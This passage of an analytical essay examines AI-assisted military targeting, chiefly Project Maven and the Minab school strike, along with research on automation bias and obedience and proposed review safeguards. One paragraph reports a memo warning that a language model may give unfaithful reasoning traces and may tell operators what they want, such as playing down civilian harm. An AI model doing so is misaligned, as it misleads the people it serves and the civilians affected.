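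These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The March sources mostly explained where the false label came from, and they are probably right about that. The building had changed and the entry was out of date before Project Maven existed. Armed forces have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used old maps to propose a target in Belgrade, and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. The strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

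But a wrong label does harm only when someone relies on it, and the March accounts were too quick to dismiss the software's role in that. According to The Washington Post, planners used Maven to suggest and rank targets while preparing the campaign. If the school went through that process, it would have appeared on an officer's screen looking much like a recently checked target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports a similar argument, that the combination of old data and a very fast, software-supported process was to blame and the language model was not.

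It is still unclear what "overreliance" means in practice. Officers may have assumed that the software had checked each entry, or trusted its ranking, or read a summary and skipped the source. The Pentagon could find out from Maven's logs, which should show who opened the underlying record and when. Interviews are less reliable, because pilots in Mosier's study remembered cues that had not been there.

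The findings deserve more weight than the early accounts because the investigators had more time and could question the people involved. But the public has only second-hand descriptions of the findings, and both explanations serve someone's interests. Blaming human error protects an expensive system that the Pentagon was planning to expand, while blaming overreliance on AI could draw attention away from commanders who reportedly dismissed its warnings.

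AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti's sources said that if reviewers notice something odd about a target, they can send it to computer-vision software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But the software is meant to find changes people miss, so it would have made more sense to run it on every old target first than to wait for a person to notice something. An internet search could have worked too, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

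An automatic comparison would have produced many false alarms, because most sites change in some way over ten years. Suppose it had flagged 300 of 1,000 targets, and each took an analyst 20 minutes to review. Ten analysts could have finished in one ten-hour day. It is more doubtful that anyone would have heeded the flags, since commanders had reportedly already bypassed one set of automatic warnings.

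### Where a sceptical operator could have stopped it

The table follows the reported sequence. The rows on the legal reviewer and the launch crew are inferences from how such strikes usually work, because no account describes what those people saw in the Minab case.

| Person | Information within reach | Chance to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Evidence that the site had changed | Only if the note could reach the targeting database |
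| Later reviewers | Images showing walls, entrances and a play area | Good, by correcting the entry in peacetime |
| Target developer, early 2026 | Alerts about old data, and access to newer images | Good, if allowed to hold the target back |
| Senior commander | Messages that targets needed new vetting | Good, by postponing targets with old data |
| Legal reviewer | Probably a file describing a military site | Poor, without asking for the date of the evidence |
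| Launch crew | Probably little more than coordinates | Almost none |

The target developer is the closest match to the operator in this debate. The only information the developer would have needed to spot the error was the date of the last real check and a current picture of the building. But the developer would also have had to doubt the official database, not just Maven. An analyst who distrusted Maven and checked its suggestion against the database would have found the building listed there as military, and could still have approved the school as a target.

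The developer also needed the authority to take a single target off the list. Without it, one person's doubts would not have mattered if senior officers had decided to go ahead with old data. In his letter, Kaine asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens after they do. The analyst in 2019 did in some sense report a concern, but somewhere it had no effect.

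People who think displays weaken judgement can cite the reported overreliance on AI and a label that apparently went unquestioned. The alerts fit their view less well. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the data as old and senior officers overrode the alerts to save time, which isn't automation bias. Junior staff may have shown automation bias if they took a target's presence on the list as proof that someone had verified it.

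The analyst who recognised the change without any reported help from AI lends some support to the view that trained people keep their judgement. The later reviewers are evidence against it, unless they also saw the school and had no way to correct the entry. There may also have been too few trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

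Of the three views, Minab best fits the one that commanders' choices matter most. Commanders reportedly knew the data was old, had time to check it and decided not to. A different order, such as one to exclude any building that nobody had looked at in the past year, would probably have saved the school even with the same software and staff. But the commanders of 2026 did not create the bad entry, and wartime pressure can't explain why reviewers kept passing it in the years before the war.

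## Will soldiers question an order that the machine supports?

The analyst who noticed a change at the Minab site in 2019 wrote it down without having to argue with an officer who wanted the strike. An operator in a war may have to argue with such an officer, who can point to the screen to support the order.

In the truck example, an operator might privately doubt that the truck is a launcher, tell the commander, or refuse an order to confirm the target. Private doubt carries no risk. Speaking up takes time and may annoy a superior, while refusing can end a career or lead to a court martial. Suppose that half of the operators who see a wrong target doubt it, half of the doubters tell a superior, and superiors call off half of the strikes they hear doubts about. Objections would then stop one wrong strike in eight. If every operator noticed the error, objections would still stop only one in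 four, because half of the operators would keep quiet and superiors would ignore half of the objections they heard. The experiments on West Point cadets and Israeli personnel provide evidence only about private doubt, since no superior was pressing for a particular answer.

### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must normally obey orders, but customary international law requires them to disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with soldiers who obey one. A person who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless all of these are true:

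- The person had a legal obligation to obey.
- The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

The treaty counts any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but American military law has a similar test, under which orders are no defence if the accused knew they were unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

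The "manifestly" unlawful standard is hard to meet. In a 1958 judgment on the killing of villagers at Kafr Qasim, an Israeli military court compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it. An order to shoot prisoners meets the standard, but an order to strike a launcher at certain coordinates does not, even if the launcher is really a drilling rig, because the order describes a lawful attack and the mistake is about the facts. An operator who honestly believes the label usually doesn't need Article 33, since the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent.

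So an operator who sees only a symbol and a score may be unable to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. The truck's score of 78 per cent doesn't show whether the attack is lawful, because the law sets no percentage at which an attack becomes lawful. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is harder still, because the operator would have to know how many people are likely to die and how much the target matters, and the screen may show neither.

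An unlawful rule can be easier to recognise than an unlawful strike. The officers who used Lavender couldn't tell which names were wrong, but they reportedly knew that about one in ten was, and that nobody would check. They had enough information to ask whether using the names this way was legal.

Refusing is also risky, because American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it can be punished if he or she turns out to be mistaken. An operator who is 60 per cent sure that the truck is a drilling rig therefore has a good reason to speak up but a weak legal basis for refusing. Speaking up requires much less certainty, and what the operator reports may oblige the commander to suspend the attack.

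Giving operators access to video of the target makes a refusal easier to justify. It also takes away an excuse, because someone who watches men feed drill pipe into the ground and still confirms the target as a launcher can hardly claim not to have known. That might tempt a nervous operator not to open the video.

The rules for commanders have gaps too. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for commanders who approve a strike recommended by AI when they have less than 90 seconds for the whole process.

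### Why an operator might keep quiet

An operator with only a vague worry is at a disadvantage when the machine gives a number, because "It doesn't look right to me" sounds like an opinion next to "78 per cent", which sounds like a measurement. The operator may also have no alternative to suggest. Talbert describes a targeting screen on which the AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. Anyone who objects at that point is in effect proposing to send the aircraft home.

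A soldier who doubts an order may also have no one to ask. The person who took the original report is somewhere else, and a targeting cell of 20 has fewer colleagues to consult than one of 2,000. Research on airline crews suggests that automation can make people talk less even when they sit side by side.

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes a NASA simulator study in which crews faced a problem involving an engine shutdown. The study compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, and crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the list. Aviation Today reports that, in what appears to be the same study, 25 per cent of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

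Army psychologist Michael Hay writes for the Modern War Institute that when the automated cues were wrong, crews followed them more often than crews with paper did, and talked less with each other before deciding. The percentages may be unreliable because they could come from very few crews. With four crews in each group, for example, the difference would be three crews against one, which could easily be chance.

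Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that a more automatic procedure discourages people from gathering information, whether they work from an electronic checklist or from memory. They warned that crews would rely on the checklist's version of the aircraft's condition and not look at the aircraft's own systems. An analyst who reads the symbol and never opens the drone video is doing much the same thing.

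The drop in conversation matters because junior people often voice a doubt as a question. "Does that look like a launcher to you?" is much easier to say to a major than "I think you're wrong." If the display already labels the object a launcher, a lieutenant may never find a natural moment to ask. Skitka's finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors fits this, since a second person helps only if the two talk.

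### Sharing the responsibility

An operator may also object less because the decision seems partly the machine's. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. In each round they had either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, and then rated how responsible they felt from −100 to 100.

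Participants rated their own responsibility at 75.2 on average when they decided alone and 69.1 when an AI system advised them. The average was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 70.8 when they had four. Both differences were statistically significant but small on the 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible when the AI advised them. The study found no significant effect of the AI's advice or the time limit on how often they attacked.

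*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, a 2025 paper from the same group, did find an effect on decisions. In its experiment, cadets received advice from either an aggressive AI or a cautious one. In morally difficult cases the advice swayed their decisions, and they felt less responsible with either system. Even an AI that recommends restraint may therefore weaken the sense of responsibility that might lead someone to object.

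In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the system and its developer. But a court can't try software, and prosecuting its developer would be hard. *Who is controlling whom* warns that people who keep the final decision could become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes. An operator could then feel less responsible while remaining just as open to blame.

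Commanders may feel less responsible as well. *Only giving orders*, a 2018 study by Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, found that people who gave orders and people who received them both had a weaker sense of having caused the result than people who chose and acted for themselves. In a targeting cell, the operator may feel that the commander decided, while the commander may feel that the staff and the software did. But a commander who orders a war crime is legally responsible for it even if the operator has a defence.

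### Soldiers' sense of agency under orders

The best-known research on soldiers measures their "sense of agency", the feeling of being the author of one's own actions. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, measured it indirectly, because people tend to flatter themselves when asked directly. People usually judge the delay between an action and its result to be shorter when they acted voluntarily. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay.

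The first experiment had 80 men, half of them first-year officer cadets in Belgium and half civilian students. They worked in pairs. One man could press a key to give his partner a real, painful electric shock and earn five cents, or press another key that gave no shock. He chose freely in 60 rounds. In another 60, an experimenter stood beside him and told him which key to press, ordering a shock half the time. The two men then swapped roles. A second experiment tested 90 other men: first-year cadets, senior cadets who had reached the rank of lieutenant, and privates.

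The table gives the main results after the researchers excluded a few participants. A lower score means a shorter estimate and so a stronger sense of agency.

| Group | Choosing freely | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| 39 civilian students | −0.168 | 0.106 |
| 38 first-year cadets (first experiment) | −0.026 | No significant difference |
| 30 senior cadets, about five years' service | −0.127 | 0.087 |
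| 27 privates, about five years' service | −0.010 | No significant difference |

Civilians had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, when they were following orders. Orders made no clear difference for first-year cadets and privates. Caspar and colleagues interpret this to mean that life in a hierarchy weakens the sense of agency even when soldiers choose freely, and that officer training can restore it.

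The scores don't support that interpretation very well. The researchers measured each man's estimates against his own average, which removes most of the information about whether one group feels more in control than another. The scores mainly reflect the gap between free choice and orders. A small gap could mean that privates feel little control in both situations, or a good deal in both. The senior cadets' larger gap could likewise mean that they feel less responsible when someone gives them an order, which would be worrying.

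The researchers also recorded the brain's response to the tone, which they treat as a sign of how fully a person processes the outcome of an action. The response under orders averaged 10.7 microvolts in senior cadets and 6.9 in privates. These measurements are better evidence for the researchers' view because they are not relative to each man's own average. But the senior cadets had university degrees and the privates needed only an elementary school certificate, so officer training may not fully explain the difference. The study also compared different men and did not follow anyone through training.

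In the first experiment, it made no difference to cadets or students whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders. Almost nobody disobeyed, so the researchers could not test whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse.

### When soldiers know they may refuse

A later study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), made refusal possible by mentioning the option to participants. It compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. Each participant lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of the hand of another person, who was secretly an actor. Each of the two sessions had 120 rounds, and in 80 of them recorded orders told the participant to shock that person.

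In early trials, nobody disobeyed, apparently because people thought it would spoil the study. So the researchers added a short statement to the instructions, including the words "you are not obliged to follow my instructions". Every cadet then refused at least one order to give a shock, and six refused more than 90 per cent of these orders. About two-thirds of the cadets refused in at least a tenth of the rounds, compared with nearly three-quarters of the civilians.

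The striking change after the added statement suggests that some people who obey may not realise they can refuse, although the researchers didn't run a controlled comparison with and without the statement. Few officers ordering an urgent strike will tell the operator that refusing is allowed.

The difference between cadets and civilians is harder to interpret. Belgian cadets can't earn extra pay during working hours, so the five cents they made from each shock went to a charity of their choice. Some may have found it easier to give a shock for a good cause.

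Cadets with a stronger sense of agency refused more often, a link that the 2020 study couldn't test. But this is only a correlation, and participants showed a weaker sense of agency when they disobeyed than when they obeyed. Training that strengthens people's sense of agency might produce more refusals, but nobody has shown that yet.

Older research suggests that obedience depends heavily on the situation. In the 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 per cent gave the maximum shock. Obedience depended partly on how close the volunteer was to the victim and to the experimenter, and on how legitimate and consistent the experimenter was. An operator at a command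 display is far from the people in the yard, who appear as a symbol at most, and may have the commander in the same room.

The consistency of orders seems especially relevant to AI. In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, two experimenters gave conflicting orders, and no participant went on to the maximum shock. A display that supports the commander's order may have the same effect as a second experimenter telling the participant to continue. If the display instead showed a warning about the target, an operator who was already uneasy might find it much easier to stop. This is a guess from experiments without AI, but it would explain how the same display could discourage objections in one case and encourage them in another.

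### Giving the objector something to point to

A display can help an operator turn a vague worry into a specific objection. "This record is four years old" is much harder for a commander to dismiss than "I have a bad feeling about this." It also takes less courage for a junior soldier to say, because he or she only has to read out a date. In the truck example, the operator could show the commander that the allied note came from the American database, or replay ten seconds of video with the drill pipe in view.

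Questioning an order that the machine supports works only if junior ranks can open the evidence behind it. When intelligence was in a locked filing system, a lieutenant who doubted a target had to trust that someone senior had seen better evidence. A shared display can show the lieutenant and the colonel the same image. It can also record that the lieutenant raised the problem, which makes it harder for the colonel to say later that nobody did.

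Showing soldiers the case against a strike may also change their minds. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 American cadets who spent three months working with either a human or a talking robot as their adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma in which saving more soldiers meant that more civilians would die. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer in some way, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The cadets may have simply followed the latest advice, but an adviser that gives only one side of a case could strongly influence people who change their answers this easily.

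Showing evidence on the screen doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The officers who reportedly overrode the alerts at Minab already had the authority to postpone the strike, so making it easier for juniors to object would not have been enough.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The most famous case of an officer distrusting a machine's warning took place on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one missile, then four more. Petrov decided that it was a false alarm, reported it as one, and waited for evidence of an attack from other sources, but none came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

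Petrov doubted the machine and, against protocol, reported his own judgement to his superiors. Nobody had ordered him to fire, so his case is weak evidence of whether a soldier would refuse a direct order to attack.

He later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had picked up nothing. The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and 9 in 10 false alarms would show that few. Someone who first thought an attack and a fault equally likely should then put the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent.

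But Petrov also called his decision a 50-50 guess, which doesn't fit such a strong argument. He may have felt the doubt first and worked out some of the reasons later. The story became public only in 1998, when his former commander Yuri Votintsev published his memoirs, and most of what we know about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave after that. By then he knew he had been right and could have misremembered his reasoning.

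We also can't know from his account what would have happened if he had passed the warning on. Other officers would have seen it, and they might have waited for the radar too. We don't hear about most of the officers who doubted a correct warning, or who believed a false one that somebody else caught.

Even with these limits, the case helps explain when a person can challenge a machine. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he had radar that did not depend on the satellites. The warning also looked odd. An operator looking at the truck has none of these advantages if the screen shows only a symbol, and a single launcher in a yard does not look odd. Doing the right thing also did little for Petrov's career. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log during the alarm.

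### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have tested how soldiers respond when AI advice agrees with a superior's direct order. The studies of agency used orders but no AI, and the drone studies used AI without an order from a superior.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, comes closest to testing this question. Trainee officers were told to open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They then watched film of people carrying a weapon or a harmless object, sometimes with an AI label that could be right or wrong. The first round had 54 trainees, and the second, which used blurred film, had 27. The labels made no significant difference in either round.

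The displays did not clearly help the trainees even where they most needed it. In one series of clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94 per cent when a man in uniform carried a rifle to 32 per cent when he carried an oddly shaped camera. But the trainees' order left the decision to them, so they were never told to shoot a particular person and had no such order to refuse.

A direct test could use trained operators, their normal display and an officer from their own service. Each operator would work through a series of ordinary targets and then meet one planted error, such as a drilling rig marked as a launcher, with video that reveals the mistake to anyone who opens it. The researchers would divide the operators at random into four groups:

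| Group | Officer | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders the strike | Label says "launcher" |
| 2 | Orders the strike | No label |
| 3 | Orders the strike | Warning that the label may be wrong |
| 4 | Leaves the decision to the operator | Label says "launcher" |

The researchers would record each operator's private doubt, any objection to the officer, and whether the operator confirmed the strike. They could measure doubt by asking for a confidential estimate of the chance that the target was real. Asking before the decision might prompt operators to speak up, so half of them should give their estimate only afterwards. Another group should see a real launcher instead of the error, because operators who object to everything aren't showing good judgement.

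The researchers could show each person only one planted error, because after that people would be looking for tricks. They would need about 93 people in each of four groups, or 372 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in objections from 50 to 30 per cent. The people who see the real launcher would be in addition to these. An army could find that many operators, although small units might need to work together.

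Realism would be harder, because nobody would die and the researchers would have to promise that the results won't affect anyone's career. Fear for one's career is part of what keeps people quiet in real units. A smaller companion study could add a real consequence by using the method in Caspar (2021), *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, in which volunteers take turns receiving mildly painful shocks. An officer would order the shock while a screen showed a recommendation for it, a recommendation against it or no recommendation.

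The most useful study would compare operators who receive the same order with and without the label. If the label reduced operators' private doubts about the target, better evidence on the screen might help. If they had just as many doubts but voiced them to the officer less often, the officer might fix much of the problem by asking what they thought before giving the order.

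## Which safeguards keep human review real

An officer can ask for an operator's opinion before giving an order, which takes almost no time and no extra staff. Most other safeguards take more of one or the other, and commanders in a war will soon drop them unless someone can show that they catch errors. This is hard to show, because the figure that armies can collect most easily is weak evidence of whether a safeguard catches errors.

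### Planted errors

The approval rate is the share of proposed targets that reviewers accept. Suppose an army slips 40 wrong recommendations, such as drilling rigs labelled as launchers, into a batch of 1,000 proposals, and the other 960 are sound. Two officers each receive the whole batch and reject 90 proposals. One examines the evidence, while the other rejects proposals at random without looking at it.

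| | Careful officer | Random officer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected (of 40) | 30 | About 4 |
| Sound targets rejected (of 960) | 60 | About 86 |
| Approval rate | 91% | 91% |
| Errors among the approved targets | 10 (1.1%) | About 36 (4.0%) |

The officer who chooses at random does not reduce the error rate, which is 4 per cent among both the proposals and the approved targets. A general who saw only the approval rates would think the two officers were equally careful. A third officer who approved 96 per cent might appear to approve proposals without checking them, and still be the best of the three if the 40 rejections were exactly the 40 errors.

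Planted errors can also help an army estimate how many real mistakes get through. Suppose a few of the 960 other targets were wrong after all, and a later investigation finds 15 real mistakes among the 60 that the careful officer rejected. If this officer catches three-quarters of all errors, there were about 20 real mistakes and the officer missed about five. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the army will overestimate the share of real mistakes its officers catch.

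Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This measures attention and may also help to maintain it. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that constant accuracy makes people careless, so an occasional planted error might keep them checking. Operators should learn afterwards which errors were planted, because they might otherwise blame the software and start rejecting good advice.

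Reviewing 40 planted targets at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours. A more serious problem is that one of them could stay on the real list and be hit by a missile. Using replays of past campaigns would avoid this, but officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual. Forty planted targets are also too few to rank good officers against each other, because someone who catches 30 of them could have a true catch rate of about 60 to 86 per cent. If promotions depend on catching errors, officers will reject more targets of every kind, so the army also has to count the sound targets they reject.

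### Answering before the machine does

One way to reduce anchoring is to hide the software's label until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The West Point cadets had to answer first, and they followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time. However, nobody has yet tested soldiers with and without this step.

Agreement between the reviewer and the machine is also stronger evidence when the reviewer answers before seeing the machine's label. Suppose each is right about 80 per cent of trucks and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 trucks, both will be right about 640, both will be wrong about 40, and they will disagree about 320. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time, and the army knows which 320 trucks need another look. In practice some trucks will be hard for both, so they would share more than 40 errors. If the reviewer sees the label first, much of the agreement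 may be copying, and nobody can tell how much.

At two minutes per truck, the first answers take 33 hours, and spending 15 minutes on each disagreement adds another 80. The method is useless for the first search of drone and satellite imagery, because nobody can record an answer about a truck that the software never showed them.

### Dates, sources and explanations

Showing the source and age of each report is comparatively easy. An officer who can see that the allied note came from the American database is less likely to count the same information twice. But information alone may not be enough, as the reported warnings before Minab suggest. A stronger safeguard would make the software hold an old entry until someone had compared it with a new image, or until a named officer had written down why the strike couldn't wait. Officers would soon learn to enter a stock phrase such as "operational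 need", so someone would have to read a sample of the reasons.

The screen is also more useful if it shows when someone last compared the building with a picture, rather than when the entry was last reviewed. At Minab, the latest review date would have made the entry look more current than it was. An old database may not record when the last comparison was made.

Explanations are a harder safeguard to judge. More detail made Israeli personnel more willing to rely on software, which is good only if the software was right. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy systems that produce "faithful and human-readable reasoning traces", or written records of how the model reached its answers. Faithfulness is the difficult part, because a language model can produce a convincing account that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Their memo also warns that a system may give operators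 the answers they want, for example by playing down civilian harm when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission.

An army could test whether explanations weaken review by attaching a plausible explanation to half of its planted errors. If reviewers caught fewer of the explained errors than the unexplained ones, the explanations would be making review worse. Explanations would probably help more if they pointed to evidence a reviewer can open, such as ten seconds of video, and included the evidence against the label. For example, a reviewer could check the statement "The mast matches a launcher, but no military vehicle has visited in four days."

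### Second reviewers and minimum times

A second reviewer helps most when looking at different evidence. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member in front of the same instruments did not reduce errors. In the example above, the careful officer let ten errors through. An equally good colleague with fresh data would catch seven or eight of them. But if eight of the ten got through because the file was wrong, a colleague reading the same file could catch at most two.

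A second review by a colleague roughly doubles the staff time. The colleague would also reject about 56 of the 900 sound targets that the first officer approved, raising the total of sound targets lost from 60 to 116. Each reviewer may relax, assuming that the other will catch any mistake.

American forces used to have some protection of this kind. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) says they relied on multiple intelligence sources and on teams who advised on the civilians around a target. Such teams are easy to cut because, when they succeed, a strike doesn't happen. Pentagon investigators listed staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter article that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

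A minimum review time is simple to order and would have prohibited the 20-second checks in Gaza, but an officer can easily evade it by letting the clock run while doing something else. Shaw and Nave's timed puzzles also give little reason to think that time alone improves checking. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 17 people working a ten-hour day.

A cap on workload might do more to keep human review real. If no reviewer may handle more than 40 targets in a ten-hour day, each target gets up to 15 minutes, and a commander who wants more strikes has to find more reviewers rather than rush the existing ones. Crews defending against incoming missiles would need an exemption.

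### Training and practice without the system

Skitka's study offers some experimental evidence that teaching people about automation errors helps them resist wrong advice, but not that it helps them notice what the system missed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on a system's output and the technical staff who maintain it. Including commanders seems wise, since commanders reportedly overrode the alerts before Minab.

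In regular practice without the software, analysts would read raw video and compare reports by hand so that they could still tell when the machine did these tasks badly. The practice would also better prepare them for losing the system to jamming or a cyberattack. Their error rate in these sessions would give the army a baseline it otherwise lacks for measuring how much a display helps or harms their performance.

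There is little evidence that soldiers are losing such skills, but Congress may ask for more. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a provision by Senators Mark Kelly (Democrat) and Tom Cotton (Republican) that would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills".

Harper reported in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users. Giving each of them one unaided day a quarter would take at least 400,000 working days a year. Most users probably never confirm or approve a target. If 5,000 do, and only they need the unaided days, the total would be 20,000 days a year, or about 90 people working full time.

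### Authority to stop a strike

Even with all these measures, an operator can be certain that a target is wrong and have no way to stop the strike. Authority to stop means that a person's objection pauses the strike until someone else has examined it. This requires a technical means, such as a button that sends a stop command to the aircraft, and a promise that the army won't punish an honest mistake. Many airlines similarly let either pilot call for another landing approach without having to justify it to the company.

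The Belgian experiments on disobedience suggest, though only indirectly, that soldiers who know they are allowed to stop a strike are more likely to stop it. Giving soldiers this permission does little about senior officers, who already had the authority to postpone striking the targets at Minab. For them, the useful addition is a record of who overrode an objection and why.

Settling operators' objections takes a modest amount of time. If operators stop 50 strikes in 1,000 and each objection takes 15 minutes to settle, the total is 12 and a half hours. But some of the 50 targets would be genuine and able to move, and a few would get away before the objection was settled.

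### Central Command's changes after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account of the US military's response to the strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

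Such a check is independent if the software compares the target record with outside evidence that could contradict it, such as a business directory, a street map or a new satellite image. A check against business listings might well have saved the Minab school. If a language model only checks the record for internal consistency, it adds almost nothing, because the Minab record may have been consistent despite being years out of date.

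The human side matters as much. In this invented case, 100 target records are out of date:

| Who looks for errors | Found where public data is good | Found where it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 50 | 50 |
| Software alone | 70 | 30 |
| Both, working independently | 85 | 65 |
| Analysts who look only at what the software flags | At most 70 | At most 30 |

The software helps analysts find more errors everywhere if they keep doing their own checks. If they stop, it still helps in a city whose schools all have web pages, but in a poor rural district they would find fewer errors than before, because they would treat the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound. The display should therefore distinguish "compared with three sources, no conflict found" from "no other source available".

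An enemy could also exploit the check by listing a barracks online as a school. That is a reason to have a person review any conflict between the sources instead of letting public data remove a target automatically. Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself.

Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases that it reads. An analyst may see a flag and drop the target but leave the wrong entry for another headquarters to find later. Something similar happened to the analyst's note in 2019. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the main target database. The same error will keep coming back unless someone has the job of correcting the source after each flag.

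The tighter procedures for refreshing targets are probably the most important of the reported changes, because more flags won't help if officers override them. But nobody has published how many targets the new checks have flagged, or what happened to those targets. Central Command could test the checks by planting 40 outdated records and counting how many reach the approval stage. Some defence officials told Bloomberg they still fear that old intelligence could cause deadly errors.

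### Directive 3000.09

Central Command made these changes itself and could reverse them. The Pentagon's main standing rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision didn't radically change the original. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators and show them what the system is doing. Developers must test the weapons realistically, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

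That last requirement would suit a command display well, but it applies to weapons, and Maven only recommends targets. A missile fired at one of those targets counts as semi-autonomous at most, because an operator selected the target. The directive doesn't cover how the operator came to select it, so a drone with a simple seeker may get more formal scrutiny than the system that recommended its target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways blame this gap on a "flawed presumption" that such systems preserve human judgement because they only shape a decision and don't carry it out.

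They would extend the directive to decision-support systems and add four duties:

- The Pentagon would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement.
- Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage.
- The software would keep logs and readable reasoning.
- Lawyers would review the system as a "means or method of warfare".

The duty to review every target carefully would be the hardest to enforce. Reviewing 1,000 targets would take 417 hours if each went through five stages of five minutes, and the rule doesn't specify how to tell whether a review was careful. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them could test this.

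CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but might also subject ordinary maps and databases to rules meant for missiles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people often use interchangeably. That would make the directive clearer, but wouldn't by itself extend it to Maven.

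The directive's future is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive in the summer, so it isn't clear what the memo changed. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to be public.

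A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their own judgement. His first concern was the safety of American troops and their allies, which is reasonable after the Patriot shootdowns.

One expert, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can waive directives or "quietly" revise them without Congress's approval. However, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so revisions are less quiet than Tsotniashvili suggests. The committees can object, but the change stands unless Congress passes a law.

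### Proposals in Congress

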